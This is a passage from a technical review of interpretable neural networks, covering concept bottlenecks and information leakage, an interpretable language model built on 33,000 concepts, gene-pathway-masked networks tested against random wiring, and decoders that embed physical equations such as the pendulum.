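For a yes-or-no concept, the target is 3 if the concept is present and −3 if it is absent. The model penalises the squared distance between the encoder's output and the target, with a coefficient γ setting the strength of the penalty. It also adds random noise with a standard deviation of 1. If the encoder outputs 2.6 for red squares on the left and 3.4 for red squares on the right, the penalty pulls both towards 3, and the noise obscures the difference that remains.

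Almudévar and colleagues measured leakage by leaving some factors off the list of concepts and estimating how much the units reduced uncertainty about those factors, beyond the reduction from the concept labels alone. The table shows this reduction as a percentage of the total uncertainty. CIFAR-10 contains photographs of ten kinds of objects and animals.

| Model | Leakage: 3D-Shapes | CIFAR-10 | Birds | Task accuracy: 3D-Shapes | CIFAR-10 | Birds |
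|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 45.5 | 19.8 | 3.8 | 100% | 72.1% | 77.4% |
| Concept bottleneck | 18.1 | 18.5 | 3.8 | 100% | 73.8% | 77.6% |
| Minimal, weak penalty | 2.5 | 18.0 | 3.4 | 100% | 72.4% | 78.3% |
| Minimal, medium penalty | 0.2 | 18.1 | 2.8 | 32.2% | 70.8% | 77.4% |
| Minimal, strong penalty | 0.0 | 17.6 | 2.4 | 30.1% | 70.5% | 73.5% |

On 3D-Shapes, the task was to name the object's shape, and the listed concepts were its hue and size. These reveal little about shape, so a model restricted to them should do little better than guess among the four shapes. The ordinary concept bottleneck was right every time, so its units for hue and size must also have encoded the shape. The same is true of the minimal model with a weak penalty. Its leakage score is only 2.5 because the score covers the hues of the floor and wall, not the object's shape. Only the stronger penalties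 reduced accuracy to the level expected from hue and size alone.

The penalty worked less well on photographs. On CIFAR-10, even the strongest setting barely reduced the leakage, and Almudévar and colleagues acknowledge that varied images make complete removal difficult. The penalty did little harm to concept accuracy, which fell from 96.3% to 95.8% on the birds at the strongest setting. It also made corrections more reliable. Correcting many concepts sometimes increased the error in ordinary concept bottlenecks, while the minimal models with weak and medium penalties generally gained the most from corrections.

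Choosing γ is harder in practice because researchers can't measure leakage about unlabelled factors. Almudévar and colleagues suggest using scores that need only the listed concepts, such as the similarity between the units and the labels, which tracked leakage fairly well in their tests.

### When the list is incomplete

A concept bottleneck is built on the assumption that the listed concepts contain everything in the image that matters for the answer. If they do not, the model must either lose accuracy or use information from outside the list. The loss of accuracy can be severe for birds. When Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, kept only 22 of the 112 attributes, an independently trained bottleneck identified 47.6% of the birds correctly.

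Low accuracy does not prove that concepts are missing. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (2025) points out that a label predictor that is too simple also causes worse predictions and more leakage. Even with a complete list of concepts, a linear predictor could need extra information in the units because it cannot combine the concepts in the right way.

One repair is the concept embedding model, which Espinosa Zarlenga and co-workers introduced in 2022. It replaces each concept unit with a block of units. For every image, the network computes one vector for the case in which the concept is present and another for the case in which it is absent, then mixes them according to the concept's predicted probability p:

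block = p × (vector if present) + (1 − p) × (vector if absent).

Suppose the vectors for "black wings" are (2, 1) and (0, 3), and p is 0.7. The block is then (1.4, 1.6). If a user confirms that the wings are black, p becomes 1 and the block becomes (2, 1). Both vectors are computed from the image, so they can also encode information about the beak, even if the beak is not on the list of concepts, and this information remains after the correction. Training randomly replaces some predicted probabilities with true labels, so the label predictor learns to handle corrections.

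The drawback is that a block named "black wings" no longer describes only the wings. In tests by Almudévar and colleagues, concept embeddings leaked more than the ordinary bottleneck on CIFAR-10 (27.2 against 18.5), though slightly less on 3D-Shapes (15.8 against 18.1). On 3D-Shapes, they also retained about twice as much information about the room's orientation, which was irrelevant to the task.

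The other common repair leaves the named units as they are and adds a channel of unlabelled units, and the label predictor takes both as input. Koh and colleagues had already described the drawback. If the extra channel also encodes the bone spur, setting the named unit to 0 may hardly change the diagnosis, because the predictor still receives that information.

Espinosa Zarlenga proposes a loss that makes this duplication less useful. During training, one sets every concept unit to its true label and measures the error in the answer:

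L = E[error of f(true concepts, extra information)].

The label predictor then benefits most from using the named units for the concepts and the extra channel for whatever the concepts leave out. An accompanying proof shows that minimising this loss maximises the useful information that the extra channel adds to the concepts. The proof assumes that a correction changes only the part of the code that holds its concept. Espinosa Zarlenga hypothesises that training tends to find such codes because they are simpler.

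The main test added 500 unlabelled units to the 22 named ones. With a large weight on the new loss, the model identified 73.3% of the birds correctly, compared with 47.6% for the independent bottleneck, and it predicted the concepts about equally well (AUC 0.937 against 0.939). Corrections also improved its accuracy, but only with the new loss.

To see whether the model used concepts in the same way as the independent bottleneck, Espinosa Zarlenga compared the two models' five largest weights for each species. On average, 4.3 of the five matched, about as many as between two independent bottlenecks with different random seeds. Without the new loss, only 2.0 matched. So the named units had a similar role in both models, but the comparison is little evidence about the other 500 units. Together, those units must matter a great deal, since accuracy rose by about 26 percentage points, even if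 few of them have a large weight. A user who reads only the 22 concepts therefore gets a partial explanation.

Espinosa Zarlenga accepts this, and argues that a less accurate model with the same 22 concepts would not explain any more. The argument is convincing for a user who wants accurate answers and working corrections. But a user who wants to know that a diagnosis rests on medical findings, and not on a hospital's mark in the corner of the X-ray, would need to know what information the unlabelled units carry. Espinosa Zarlenga considers such shortcuts a legitimate concern, but one that affects neural networks in general, and leaves them aside.

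The two positions are compatible in principle. Almudévar and colleagues propose, as future work, adding an unlabelled unit or block to their minimal model. The penalty would keep information unrelated to each named concept out of its unit, and the extra block would hold the remaining information.

### Hidden concepts that contradict the listed ones

A missing concept can reduce accuracy, and it can also make the relationship between two listed concepts look contradictory. Parisini, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026) study this second effect in *Concept frustration*. They imagine a traveller who believes that the Earth is flat and navigates by the distances to the North and South Poles. On the surface, moving closer to one pole means moving away from the other, so the traveller expects the two distances to change in opposite directions. Going underground reduces both distances, which looks contradictory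 to a traveller who lacks the hidden concept, depth.

More generally, let Z be the similarity between two listed concepts, and let S₁ and S₂ be their similarities to a hidden one. The three are frustrated if

sign(Z) ≠ sign(S₁ × S₂).

In the example, Z is negative. Depth has a negative relationship with both distances, so the product S₁ × S₂ is positive.

Parisini and colleagues derive the effect on accuracy for a simple model in which all the concepts are Gaussian and the answer depends on the sign of their weighted sum plus noise. The best possible classifier that knows only the listed concepts has an accuracy of

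½ + (1/π) arctan √(signal / remainder).

The signal is the variance in the weighted sum that the listed concepts can predict, and the remainder is the variance they cannot predict.

Suppose the two distances have variance 1 and correlation −0.5, every concept has weight 1, and the remainder is 1. If depth is unrelated to the distances, the signal is 1 and the accuracy is 75%. If depth has a covariance of −0.25 with each distance, the signal falls to 0.25 and the accuracy to 65%, because the hidden concept partly cancels the effect of the listed ones. But if depth had a weight of −1, the same covariances would increase the signal to 2.25 and the accuracy to 81%. Whether frustration reduces accuracy therefore depends on the hidden concept's weight in the task.

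In 600 simulated data sets, concept bottlenecks were less accurate when the hidden concepts contradicted the listed ones than when they reinforced them. An ordinary network showed no significant difference between the two conditions, so the task itself had not become harder.

To look for frustration in real data, the group took candidates for the hidden concept from a sparse autoencoder, which rebuilds a network's activations from a large set of features, only a few of which are active at a time. They then compared the directions of these features with those of the listed concepts, giving more weight to directions that affected an ordinary classifier's answer. Without this weighting, the score did not detect frustration.

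One task was to recognise sarcasm in 28,000 headlines, where positive and negative sentiment are opposed but the intensity of sentiment rises with both. The other was to distinguish gulls from terns, where a solid wing pattern had a similar conflicting relationship with white upperparts and a gull-like shape. In both tasks, adding the third concept to the bottleneck reduced the frustration between the first two.

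The evidence is weak, since the p-value was 0.049 in both tasks and came from ten cross-validation runs with overlapping training data. Parisini and colleagues also knew the missing concept in advance. They have shown that the score changes when they add the right concept, but they have not yet used it to discover a missing concept.

### Thirty-three thousand concepts for a language model

No list of concepts could determine the next word in a text, so a concept bottleneck for language has to work with an incomplete list. In 2024, Aya Abdelsalam Ismail and co-workers extended concept bottlenecks to models that generate data. They added an unlabelled channel and a loss that encouraged its vectors to be perpendicular to those of the labelled concepts. Perpendicular vectors can still carry overlapping information, because the activity along them can rise and fall together.

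Ismail also worked on a much larger attempt, from the company Guide Labs. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) describes Steerling-8B, a language model with eight billion parameters. The team first had to create the labels. Their system, Atlas, extracted hundreds of millions of tags from millions of documents and merged them into more than 33,000 concepts, ranging from broad topics such as sport to matters of style such as sarcasm. They then trained a network to recognise these concepts in short passages and used it to label more than a trillion tokens (words or pieces of words).

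Steerling-8B is a masked diffusion model. During training, it receives text in which a random share of the tokens has been hidden, and the main loss measures how well it predicts them:

L = average of −log p(hidden token | corrupted text).

Like any concept bottleneck, Steerling-8B also needs a concept loss. Hiding tokens during training is also useful for finding out which words in a prompt matter, because one way to do this is to hide a word and see how the output changes. An ordinary language model may never have been trained on text with such gaps, but Steerling-8B was trained on it throughout.

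The concept module sits between the transformer and the final layer, which gives each possible token a score called a logit. The module divides the transformer's hidden state into labelled concepts, further concepts without labels, and a remainder. The final layer is linear, so the logit of a token y divides in the same way:

logit(y) = Σ_c φ_c(y) + ρ(y),

where φ_c(y) is the contribution of concept c and ρ(y) that of the remainder.

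Suppose the word "goal" has a logit of 3.0, made up of 1.8 from the concept "sport", −0.2 from "finance", 0.9 from unlabelled concepts and 0.5 from the remainder. Removing "sport" reduces the logit to exactly 1.2. The contributions add up much as they do in an additive decoder, but a linear sum cannot by itself determine what its parts represent, so Steerling-8B relies on the labels for that.

Madsen and colleagues fix the list of named concepts before training, and the model has to use the concept module to produce its output. This is the main difference from a sparse autoencoder, which researchers train on a finished model. Madsen and colleagues cite evidence that sparse autoencoders trained with different random seeds find different features. They do not claim that the rest of their own model is understandable, and the transformer that computes the concept activations is as opaque as any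 other.

### What the language model costs, and what its developers have measured

Guide Labs reports that the concept module accounts for 4% of Steerling-8B's parameters. To measure its effect on performance, Madsen and colleagues trained diffusion models and ordinary next-token predictors, with and without concepts, across a thousandfold range of computing power. They found that concepts imposed a small, fixed penalty on the scaling trend regardless of model size.

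Steerling-8B's average benchmark score was within about 10% of the scores of open models of similar size, each trained with roughly 2 to 16 times as much computing power. This comparison shows that the model is usable, but it does not isolate how much the concepts reduce performance, because the other models also differ in their data and training. The experiments with and without the concept module are better evidence on that question.

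More surprisingly, the model's developers claim that larger models were easier to interpret. With more computing power, the models predicted concepts more accurately, kept the labelled and unlabelled parts further apart, and relied more on concepts and less on the remainder for each prediction. But the developers also designed the measures and trained the network that supplied the labels, and closer agreement with those labels doesn't necessarily mean closer agreement with human readers.

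Steering works by strengthening or weakening a concept's contribution while the model writes. Madsen and colleagues describe a procedure in which a user finds the concept behind an unwanted output, looks up similar training passages, and then changes the concept without retraining. The sum guarantees the immediate effect on each logit, but only experiments can show whether steering produces the intended paragraph, because every new word changes the text from which the transformer computes the next activations.

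The sum does not prevent leakage either. Madsen and colleagues give the example of a concept named "sports" that also carries hidden information about gender. The model would still correctly calculate how much the concept contributes to each word. But a user who turned "sports" down could also change how the text refers to men and women, and the breakdown would attribute the whole change to sports.

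## Networks wired from known gene pathways

A concept bottleneck needs labels for the properties on its list. Biologists rarely have such labels for the processes inside a cell, but they know many of the genes that take part in each process. A group of genes that work together on one task, such as defence against a virus, is called a pathway. Databases such as Reactome and the Gene Ontology list the genes in thousands of pathways. Some networks therefore have one hidden unit per pathway and connect it only to the genes on that pathway's list. The generative factors are the pathways' activities. The data are usually measurements of gene expression, which is how much RNA a cell makes from each gene.

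### Removing connections with a mask

A decoder of this kind computes the expression of every gene from the pathway units:

x = (M ⊙ W)z + b.

Here z holds the values of the units, W the weights and b a constant for each gene. The mask M has a 1 where a gene is on a pathway's list and a 0 everywhere else. Multiplying M and W entry by entry removes the connections where M is 0. Training changes W and b but not M.

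In the following invented example, pathway 1 contains genes A, B and C, pathway 2 contains C and D, and b is zero.

| Gene | Weight from unit 1 | Weight from unit 2 | Expression when z = (2, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | masked | 1.0 |
| B | 1.0 | masked | 2.0 |
| C | 0.4 | 0.6 | 1.4 |
| D | masked | 2.0 | 2.0 |

Raising the first unit from 2 to 3 changes A, B and C to 1.5, 3.0 and 1.8, but leaves D at 2.0.

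The mask rules out codes in which both units hold mixtures of the two activities. Only the first unit can affect gene A, so a model that reproduces A perfectly must encode the first activity in that unit, up to scaling and an added constant. The same reasoning applies to gene D and the second unit. The argument holds without labels, even if the activities are correlated.

It requires each pathway to have at least one gene that no other pathway contains. If every gene in pathway 2 also belonged to pathway 1, the second unit could hold a mixture of both pathways' activities and the network could still reproduce its input perfectly. Two pathways with identical gene lists would be interchangeable.

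### Pathway activity in single cells

In *VEGA is an interpretable generative model for inferring biological network activity*, Seninge, Anastopoulos and colleagues (2021) built a VAE with such a decoder. VEGA's encoder is an ordinary deep network that receives all the genes. The decoder is a single masked linear layer with non-negative weights, so increasing a unit's value never lowers the expression of any gene on its list.

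Pathway databases are incomplete, and some of their pathways overlap. A few spare units connect to every gene, so they can represent genes that are on no list and variation that the pathways don't explain. Seninge and colleagues recommend at most 16 spare units, because more could capture information that the pathway units should represent. Dropout, which switches off randomly chosen units during training, helps with the overlap. A VAE favours uncorrelated units, so without dropout it might use only one of several overlapping pathways.

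One experiment used 674 Reactome pathways and 18,868 immune cells, some of them treated with interferon-β, a protein that triggers antiviral defences. The unit for interferon signalling separated treated from untreated cells. In another data set, from lab-grown brain tissue, the unit for cell division predicted 64% of the variation in the expression of MKI67, a standard marker of dividing cells. MKI67 was not on that unit's gene list, so the wiring alone doesn't explain the match. But the test is only partly independent, because VEGA's encoder can also use genes outside the list.

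### When a gene list is wrong

Suppose that pathway 1 also raises the expression of gene D in the example, with a weight of 1, but the database doesn't list this connection. The true expression of D is z₁ + 2z₂. The model can still reproduce all four genes perfectly by storing z₁ + 2z₂ in its second unit. Gene D gets a weight of 1 from this unit, and gene C gets 0.1 from the first unit and 0.3 from the second. For activities of 2 and 1, the second unit holds 4, so D is 4.0 and C is still 0.2 + 1.2 = 1.4. The second unit now has leakage from pathway 1, but the reconstruction error can't be used to detect it because the error is still zero.

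A fifth gene that only pathway 2 controls would expose the mistake. To reproduce this gene, the second unit would have to follow pathway 2 alone, and it could then no longer reproduce D. Long lists with many unshared genes therefore give some protection against single errors, although the error in D would remain. Seninge and colleagues describe VEGA's fixed connections as a limitation because they leave no way to correct the database.

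Lotfollahi, Rybakov and colleagues (2023), in *Biologically informed deep learning to query gene programs in single-cell atlases*, soften the mask. Their model, expiMap, is also a VAE with a linear decoder, but it can connect a unit to genes outside its list at a cost of

γ × (sum of |wᵢⱼ| over all genes i not on list j).

expiMap penalizes the weights that VEGA forbids. Each of these weights stays at zero unless increasing it improves the rest of the loss faster than the penalty grows. In the example with five genes, unit 1 could acquire the missing connection to D. With four genes, the mixed code already fits perfectly without an extra connection, so the softened mask would not correct it.

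A second penalty, on the overall size of each unit's weights, switches off entire pathways that are redundant or don't help reconstruction. The user can also add units when new data arrive, while the old weights stay frozen. A further penalty discourages unlabelled new units from depending statistically on the existing ones.

To test these features, Lotfollahi and colleagues removed all B cells (a type of immune cell) from the first training set, along with the main gene lists for B cells and interferon. They then added new data that contained B cells and interferon-treated cells, and gave the model four new units. One unit started from a B-cell list and ended with 84 active genes, 66 from the list and 18 additions. Nine of the additions were B-cell markers according to a separate statistical test.

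The other three units had no gene list. One came to distinguish myeloid cells (another group of immune cells), and one captured the response to interferon. The third stayed off for most of the training, then began to respond to dendritic cells. Spare units can represent a process that is missing from the database, but someone must still work out what each one represents. The researchers did this by comparing each unit's most influential genes with known lists, and they acknowledge that confirming these interpretations takes expert knowledge.

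When the group removed the five pathways that best distinguished interferon-treated cells and retrained the model without adding such units, the model wrongly mixed treated and untreated cells.

### From genes to a prediction

Other networks use the same mask in the opposite direction, from genes to pathways to a final answer. Each layer computes

y = f((M ⊙ W)ᵀx + b),

where x holds the gene values and f is a nonlinear function. In the four-gene example, the first pathway unit would receive only A, B and C. Nothing in the usual loss requires this unit to measure the activity of its pathway. It can hold any weighted sum of the three genes that helps to predict the answer.

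In 2018, Jianzhu Ma and co-workers introduced DCell, a neural network whose structure follows the Gene Ontology, a hierarchy in which small parts of the cell's machinery belong to larger ones. They trained it on several million yeast genotypes to predict how deleting genes affects growth. According to the review *Incorporating biological structure into machine learning models in biomedicine*, DCell predicted growth about as well as an unconstrained network. The review also describes a network for predicting protein function that followed the Gene Ontology. Its developers later built a network that ignored the hierarchy and performed better.

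*Knowledge-primed neural networks enable biologically interpretable deep learning on single-cell sequencing data* (Fortelny and Bock, 2020) assigns each hidden unit to a protein instead of a pathway, and each connection to a known regulatory interaction. One of its networks used a T cell's gene expression to predict whether the cell's receptor had been stimulated, with a median AUC of 0.984. Fully connected networks with the same number of units scored between 0.948 and 0.985, depending on the number of layers. The best of them had 151 times as many connections as the knowledge-primed network.

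*Biologically informed deep neural network for prostate cancer discovery* (Elmarakeby, Hwang and colleagues, 2021) introduces P-NET, a network that distinguishes primary from metastatic prostate cancer. Its inputs are the mutations and the gained or lost copies of each gene in a tumour. These feed into a layer of gene units, followed by five layers representing 3,007 Reactome pathways, which become more general with each layer. The mask leaves about 71,000 weights, compared with more than 270 million in a fully connected network with the same units.

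Using data from 1,013 tumours, 333 of them metastatic, P-NET reached an AUC of 0.93. On tumours from two other studies, it correctly classified 73% of the primary and 80% of the metastatic cases. It also did better than a fully connected network with the same number of weights, and the difference was significant for training sets of up to 500 tumours.

### Rewiring the network at random

A comparison with a fully connected network cannot show that the biological knowledge is useful, because the mask also makes the network sparse, and sparse networks often learn better from small data sets however they are wired. Caranzano, Pancotti and colleagues (2025), in *Sparsity is All You Need*, therefore compared 15 published pathway models with randomly rewired versions of themselves. They kept the number of genes in each pathway but chose the genes at random. In the four-gene example, unit 1 would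 still have three genes, perhaps A, C and D. They ran each version on 20 random splits of the data into training and test sets.

The table shows mean scores for six of the models. Ranges cover different choices of which connections to randomise.

| Model | Task | Score | Known pathways | Random wiring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P-NET | Metastatic prostate cancer | AUC | 0.899 | 0.887–0.896 |
| PINNet | Alzheimer's disease | AUC | 0.974 | 0.974 |
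| PASNet | Long or short survival | AUC | 0.600 | 0.608 |
| DeepKEGG | Return of cancer | AUC | 0.892 | 0.897 |
| BINN | Disease type from proteins | Accuracy | 0.944 | 0.937–0.958 |
| PathDNN | Response to drugs | R² | 0.801 | 0.806 |

None of the 15 models was significantly better with the known pathways, and three (DeepKEGG, PathDNN and MPVNN) were significantly better with random wiring. For five models, the group repeated the test with 30 different random wirings and found that the first random wiring's results had not been unusually good. The training settings did not favor the random versions, because the group either took the settings from the original models or tuned them on the pathway versions.

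The review *Visible neural networks for multi-omics integration* reports that two versions of PINNet outperformed models without biological information. But PINNet has the same AUC with random wiring as with the known pathways, so its advantage over those models may have come from sparsity.

The differences are small, however, and a nonsignificant result does not prove that two versions are equally good. P-NET's AUC had a standard deviation of about 0.02 across runs, so a real difference of 0.01 could go undetected. Larger effects in opposite directions can also cancel out in an average. MPVNN predicts survival in ten kinds of cancer. With random wiring, its concordance index, which measures how well it ranks patients by risk, was 0.095 higher for colorectal cancer but 0.112 lower for liver cancer.

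The random control also changes more than the biological meaning of the connections. It doesn't preserve the number of pathways per gene, so genes that belong to many pathways lose most of their extra connections. In some models, genes that were on no pathway list can gain connections. If these genes are informative, random wiring has an advantage that does not come from sparsity. Caranzano and colleagues suggest that missing genes may be one reason pathway models do no better.

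The databases don't seem to supply an ideal number of connections either. When the group varied the share of removed connections from 60% to 99% in five models, BINN and DeepKEGG did significantly better at a level other than the one set by their database, while the other three showed no significant difference. This comparison somewhat favours the alternative levels, because the group chose the best one using the test data.

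*Expanding P-NET, a multi-purpose biologically informed deep learning framework* (Glettig, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), by a team that includes P-NET's original developers, reports its own random control, a network with the same number of connections placed at random. The new version of P-NET had a median AUC of 0.91 on the prostate data. The random network performed similarly, as did traditional methods such as random forests, which combine many decision trees. Overall, there is good evidence that sparsity can improve prediction, but little evidence that the choice of pathways does.

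### Random restarts, overlapping pathways and hub genes

People use these networks mainly to find out which pathways matter in a disease. They compute an importance score for each hidden unit, which estimates how much the unit contributes to the network's output, and see which pathways the top-scoring units are named after. Units in a randomly wired network have no pathway names, so pathway wiring could still be worthwhile if the ranking were trustworthy.

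Overlap between pathways is one reason to doubt that a hidden unit's weight reflects how important its pathway is. Fortelny and Bock simulated a network in which two hidden units received the same useful information. Across repeated training runs, the weights of the two units had a correlation of −0.79, because the network could rely on either one. Dropout on the hidden units made both weights consistently high. With real pathways that share many genes, a single run without dropout could therefore give a large weight to one pathway and almost none to an equally informative one.

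Esser-Skala and Fortelny (2023), in *Reliable interpretability of biology-inspired deep neural networks*, retrained P-NET 50 times with different random starting weights. All the copies predicted about equally well, and many units kept similar scores, but others changed considerably. In two of the pathway layers, the published network's top-ranked unit ranked second in the retrained networks. A related model, DTox, was much less stable, with correlations between scores from different runs ranging from −0.98 to 0.98. Esser-Skala and Fortelny reviewed 25 models of this kind, only one of which had been trained repeatedly.

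Even a perfectly stable ranking of units by importance could be wrong, because some genes and pathways are hubs. They have far more connections than the rest, so they receive information from many inputs whatever the task. To measure this effect, Esser-Skala and Fortelny trained P-NET on artificial data in which every input predicted the answer perfectly. All units should have been equally important, but some consistently scored much higher than others.

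They also shuffled the labels of the real tumours, which left nothing to learn, and the AUC fell to about 0.5. Yet the importance scores were again reproducible, about as large as the original ones, and correlated with them at 0.48. P-NET already divides the scores of the most connected units by their number of connections, but this correction counts only direct neighbours. The bias depended more on how many units could reach a given unit through the whole network.

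Esser-Skala and Fortelny propose comparing each unit's score with its score under shuffled labels. After this correction, the gene for the androgen receptor, which has a well-established role in prostate cancer, remained important. The score of TP53, a gene with many functions, became negative. To check that the correction made the scores more specific, they trained P-NET on four kinds of cancer. The correlations between cancers ranged from 0.55 to 0.83 before the correction and from −0.02 to 0.47 after it. Noise could explain part of this drop, since subtracting one uncertain score from another also weakens correlations. A negative score doesn't prove that a gene is irrelevant, because a hub can also be a real cause. For example, Elmarakeby and colleagues describe TP53 as a known driver of prostate cancer.

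Hub bias makes another result harder to interpret. Glettig and colleagues found that the importance of pathway units varied less between runs in P-NET than in the random network, which they take as evidence that the units represent real biology. But P-NET's scores are also reproducible when the labels are meaningless, so uneven connections could explain at least some of this stability. If the random network had new wiring in every run, its units would also have had nothing in common between runs. For individual genes, P-NET's rankings were less stable than those of two traditional methods, random forests and support vector machines.

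### Whether a unit follows its pathway

A unit can have a stable importance score without measuring the activity of the pathway it is named after. The evidence that units measure this activity is better for VEGA and expiMap than for the supervised networks. The decoders in both models must reproduce the genes on each list, and several units responded as expected to treatments or cell types that the researchers already knew. But these checks cover a few well-understood processes, and neither model was among the 15 that Caranzano and colleagues rewired.

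Most of the evidence on the supervised networks concerns genes. Caranzano and colleagues examined the 100 most important inputs of DeepKEGG and found 21 known tumour-related features with the real pathways and 20 with random wiring. In PINNet, genes with known links to Alzheimer's disease were significantly more important than other genes with both real and random wiring. A network can therefore find relevant genes without pathway information, so finding them doesn't show that its hidden units represent the pathways they are named after. Caranzano and colleagues suggest that such units may combine several unrelated signals.

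Elmarakeby and colleagues also tested one of P-NET's findings in the laboratory. The network had ranked the gene MDM4 as important, and disabling this gene slowed the growth of prostate cancer cells. MDM4 also remained important after the correction for hub bias. This supports P-NET as a way to find candidate genes for treatment, but the experiment did not measure whether any pathway unit followed the activity of its pathway.

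## Decoders that contain physical equations

Physicists often know the equation that connects a factor to the data. If a decoder contains that equation, one latent unit can represent one of its parameters, such as the frequency of a pendulum. The equation fixes the whole relationship between the unit and the data, whereas a pathway mask fixes only which genes a unit can affect, and the size of each effect is learned in training.

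### A latent unit that sets a pendulum's frequency

A frictionless pendulum obeys

θ″ + ω² sin θ = 0,

where θ is its angle, θ″ its angular acceleration and ω its natural frequency. A small swing back and forth takes 2π/ω seconds. Suppose each data point is a recording of one pendulum's angle at 50 moments, and the pendulums differ in length and therefore in frequency. The encoder turns a recording into a single number, and the decoder uses that number as ω. Starting from the first recorded angle, a solver then computes the rest of the motion in small time steps. For a pendulum at rest at an angle of 1 radian with ω = 2, the acceleration is −4 × sin 1 = −3.37. After a step of 0.05 seconds the velocity is −0.17, and after another step the angle has fallen to 0.99.

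Each solver step uses only simple operations with known derivatives, so gradients can pass back through it to the encoder, which learns without labels. If the encoder outputs 3 for a pendulum with ω = 2, the decoder produces a period of 2.1 seconds instead of 3.1. Moving the output towards 2 improves the reconstruction.

The pendulum equation in the decoder always treats the hidden unit's value as the frequency ω, so the unit must hold ω in physical units. An ordinary decoder could work equally well if the unit held ω² or 1/ω, and most other constraints leave the unit's scale open. This holds only if the equation is correct, and an equation that omits friction doesn't exactly describe a real pendulum.

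### When the equation leaves out friction

Friction adds a term to the equation:

θ″ + ω² sin θ + αθ′ = 0,

where θ′ is the angular velocity and α the strength of the friction. If the decoder contains only the frictionless equation, no value of ω can reproduce a swing that dies away. Training then finds the value with the smallest error, which is usually not the true frequency. Yin, Le Guen and colleagues (2020), in *Augmenting Physical Models with Deep Networks for Complex Dynamics Forecasting*, point out that this value also depends on the length of the recording.

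Suppose a pendulum with small swings starts from rest, with ω = √2 ≈ 1.41 and strong friction, α = 2. Fitting the frictionless equation to the first second of motion gives ω ≈ 1.10, and fitting it to the first three seconds gives ω ≈ 0.69. Friction slows the pendulum, and the frictionless equation can fit the slower motion only with a lower ω, so the unit meant to encode ω also varies with friction.

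A natural repair is to add a neural network f to the equation:

θ″ + ω² sin θ + f(θ, θ′) = 0.

The network could learn only the friction term, with ω at its true value. But it could also learn (2 − ω²) sin θ + 2θ′, which gives a perfect fit for any ω. With ω = 0, for example, the network would produce the whole motion by itself. *Sharpness-Aware Hybrid Model Learning for Architecture-Agnostic Parameter Estimation* (Takeishi, 2026) describes this problem using the lowest loss the network can reach for each value of the physical parameter. If the network is flexible enough, this loss is about the same for every value, so minimizing the loss does not favor the true one.

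### The smallest correction that fits

Yin and colleagues propose choosing the parameter that leaves the network as little to do as possible. Their method, APHYNITY, describes how the state X of the system (for a pendulum, its angle and velocity) changes over time as the sum of a physical part and a learned part:

dX/dt = F_p(X) + F_a(X).

It then looks for the pair with the smallest ‖F_a‖ among all pairs that reproduce the training data exactly. The size ‖F_a‖ comes from squaring the correction at every training state and adding up the results. In practice, training minimises

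‖F_a‖ + λ × (error in the predicted trajectories),

and raises λ as long as errors remain.

They prove that there is exactly one best pair under mild conditions, which the pendulum meets. However, a unique answer can still be wrong. In the small-swing example, the correction must supply the acceleration (ω² − 2)θ − 2θ′. Its average square is smallest when

ω² = 2 + 2 × (average of θθ′) / (average of θ²).

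Yin and colleagues obtain the true value, 2, for this equation, but that requires the angle and velocity to be uncorrelated across the training states. If the only recording follows the pendulum from release until it stops, θθ′ is negative on average because θ² shrinks overall, and the formula gives ω² = 0.67. Lighter friction reduces this bias, and starting recordings at varied angles and speeds can also help.

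The experiments used simulated pendulums, waves, and a reaction–diffusion system, in which two substances spread and react. All recordings of a given system had the same physical parameters, so the model learned one value for each parameter and needed no encoder. The table shows the average percentage error in the physical parameters.

| System | Equation alone | With an unrestricted network | APHYNITY |
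|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum, friction missing | 13.2 | 4.5 | 4.0 |
| Waves, damping missing | 10.4 | 0.51 | 0.31 |
| Reaction–diffusion, reactions missing | 67.6 | 8.4 | 2.3 |
| Pendulum, complete equation | 0.45 | 4.65 | 0.39 |
| Waves, complete equation | 1.38 | 0.71 | 0.70 |
| Reaction–diffusion, complete equation | 0.17 | 25.4 | 0.096 |

When the equation was incomplete, adding any network brought most of the improvement, and limiting the network's correction made little further difference for the pendulum. The limit mattered most when the reaction–diffusion equation was already complete, because an unrestricted network then raised the error from 0.17% to 25.4%.

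### Training the encoder on simulated pendulums

Takeishi and Kalousis (2021), in *Physics-Integrated Variational Autoencoders for Robust and Interpretable Generative Modeling*, built a VAE in which every recording has its own frequency. One latent unit supplies ω to the frictionless equation, and the others, z_A, supply information to neural networks that correct the motion. The simulated pendulums also had friction and a periodic external force, both missing from the equation. The loss adds three penalties to the usual VAE loss:

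VAE loss + λ₁R₁ + λ₂R₂ + λ₃R₃.

- R₁ measures the difference between the full decoder and a reduced one without the networks. If the correction is simply added to the equation, this penalty includes its average square, which APHYNITY also keeps small. R₁ also pulls the latent values towards their prescribed distributions.
- R₂ = ‖g₁(x, z_A) − x̂(ω̂)‖² trains the first part of the encoder, g₁, to turn a real recording x into its frictionless counterpart. The target x̂(ω̂) is the motion that the equation alone produces at the inferred frequency ω̂.
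- R₃ = ‖g₂(x̂(ω*)) − ω*‖² trains the second part, g₂, on simulations. The computer draws a frequency ω*, simulates a frictionless pendulum, and trains g₂ to recover ω*. This provides labelled examples without anyone measuring a real pendulum's frequency.

A second experiment simulated a quantity that spreads out while a current carries it along. The decoder's equation described only the spreading. The table shows mean absolute errors over 20 runs.

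| Model | Pendulum: reconstruction | Pendulum: ω | Spreading: reconstruction | Spreading: coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equation only | 1.55 | 0.232 | 0.393 | 0.0103 |
| Network only | 0.438 | – | 0.0396 | – |
| Both, no penalties | 0.370 | 1.04 | 0.0404 | 0.258 |
| Both, all penalties | 0.363 | 0.229 | 0.0437 | 0.0095 |
| Without R₁ | 0.396 | 0.889 | 0.0461 | 0.0444 |
| Without R₂ | 0.372 | 0.223 | 0.0747 | 0.199 |
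| Without R₃ | 0.381 | 0.276 | 0.0588 | 0.0548 |

Without the penalties, the model reproduced the pendulum recordings almost as well, but its frequency estimates were off by 1.04 on average, a large error given that a typical pendulum in the paper's illustrations has ω ≈ 2.15. R₁ was by far the most important penalty for the pendulum, but all three were necessary in the second experiment.

The full method estimated ω no better than the equation alone. The penalties therefore kept the network from overriding the equation, but they did not remove the error caused by its missing terms. Unlike the equation alone, the full model also reproduced the data. It could continue a trajectory beyond the 2.5 seconds covered in training, and changing its frequency unit altered the motion much as changing the real frequency would.

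### Identifying parameters when the equation is wrong

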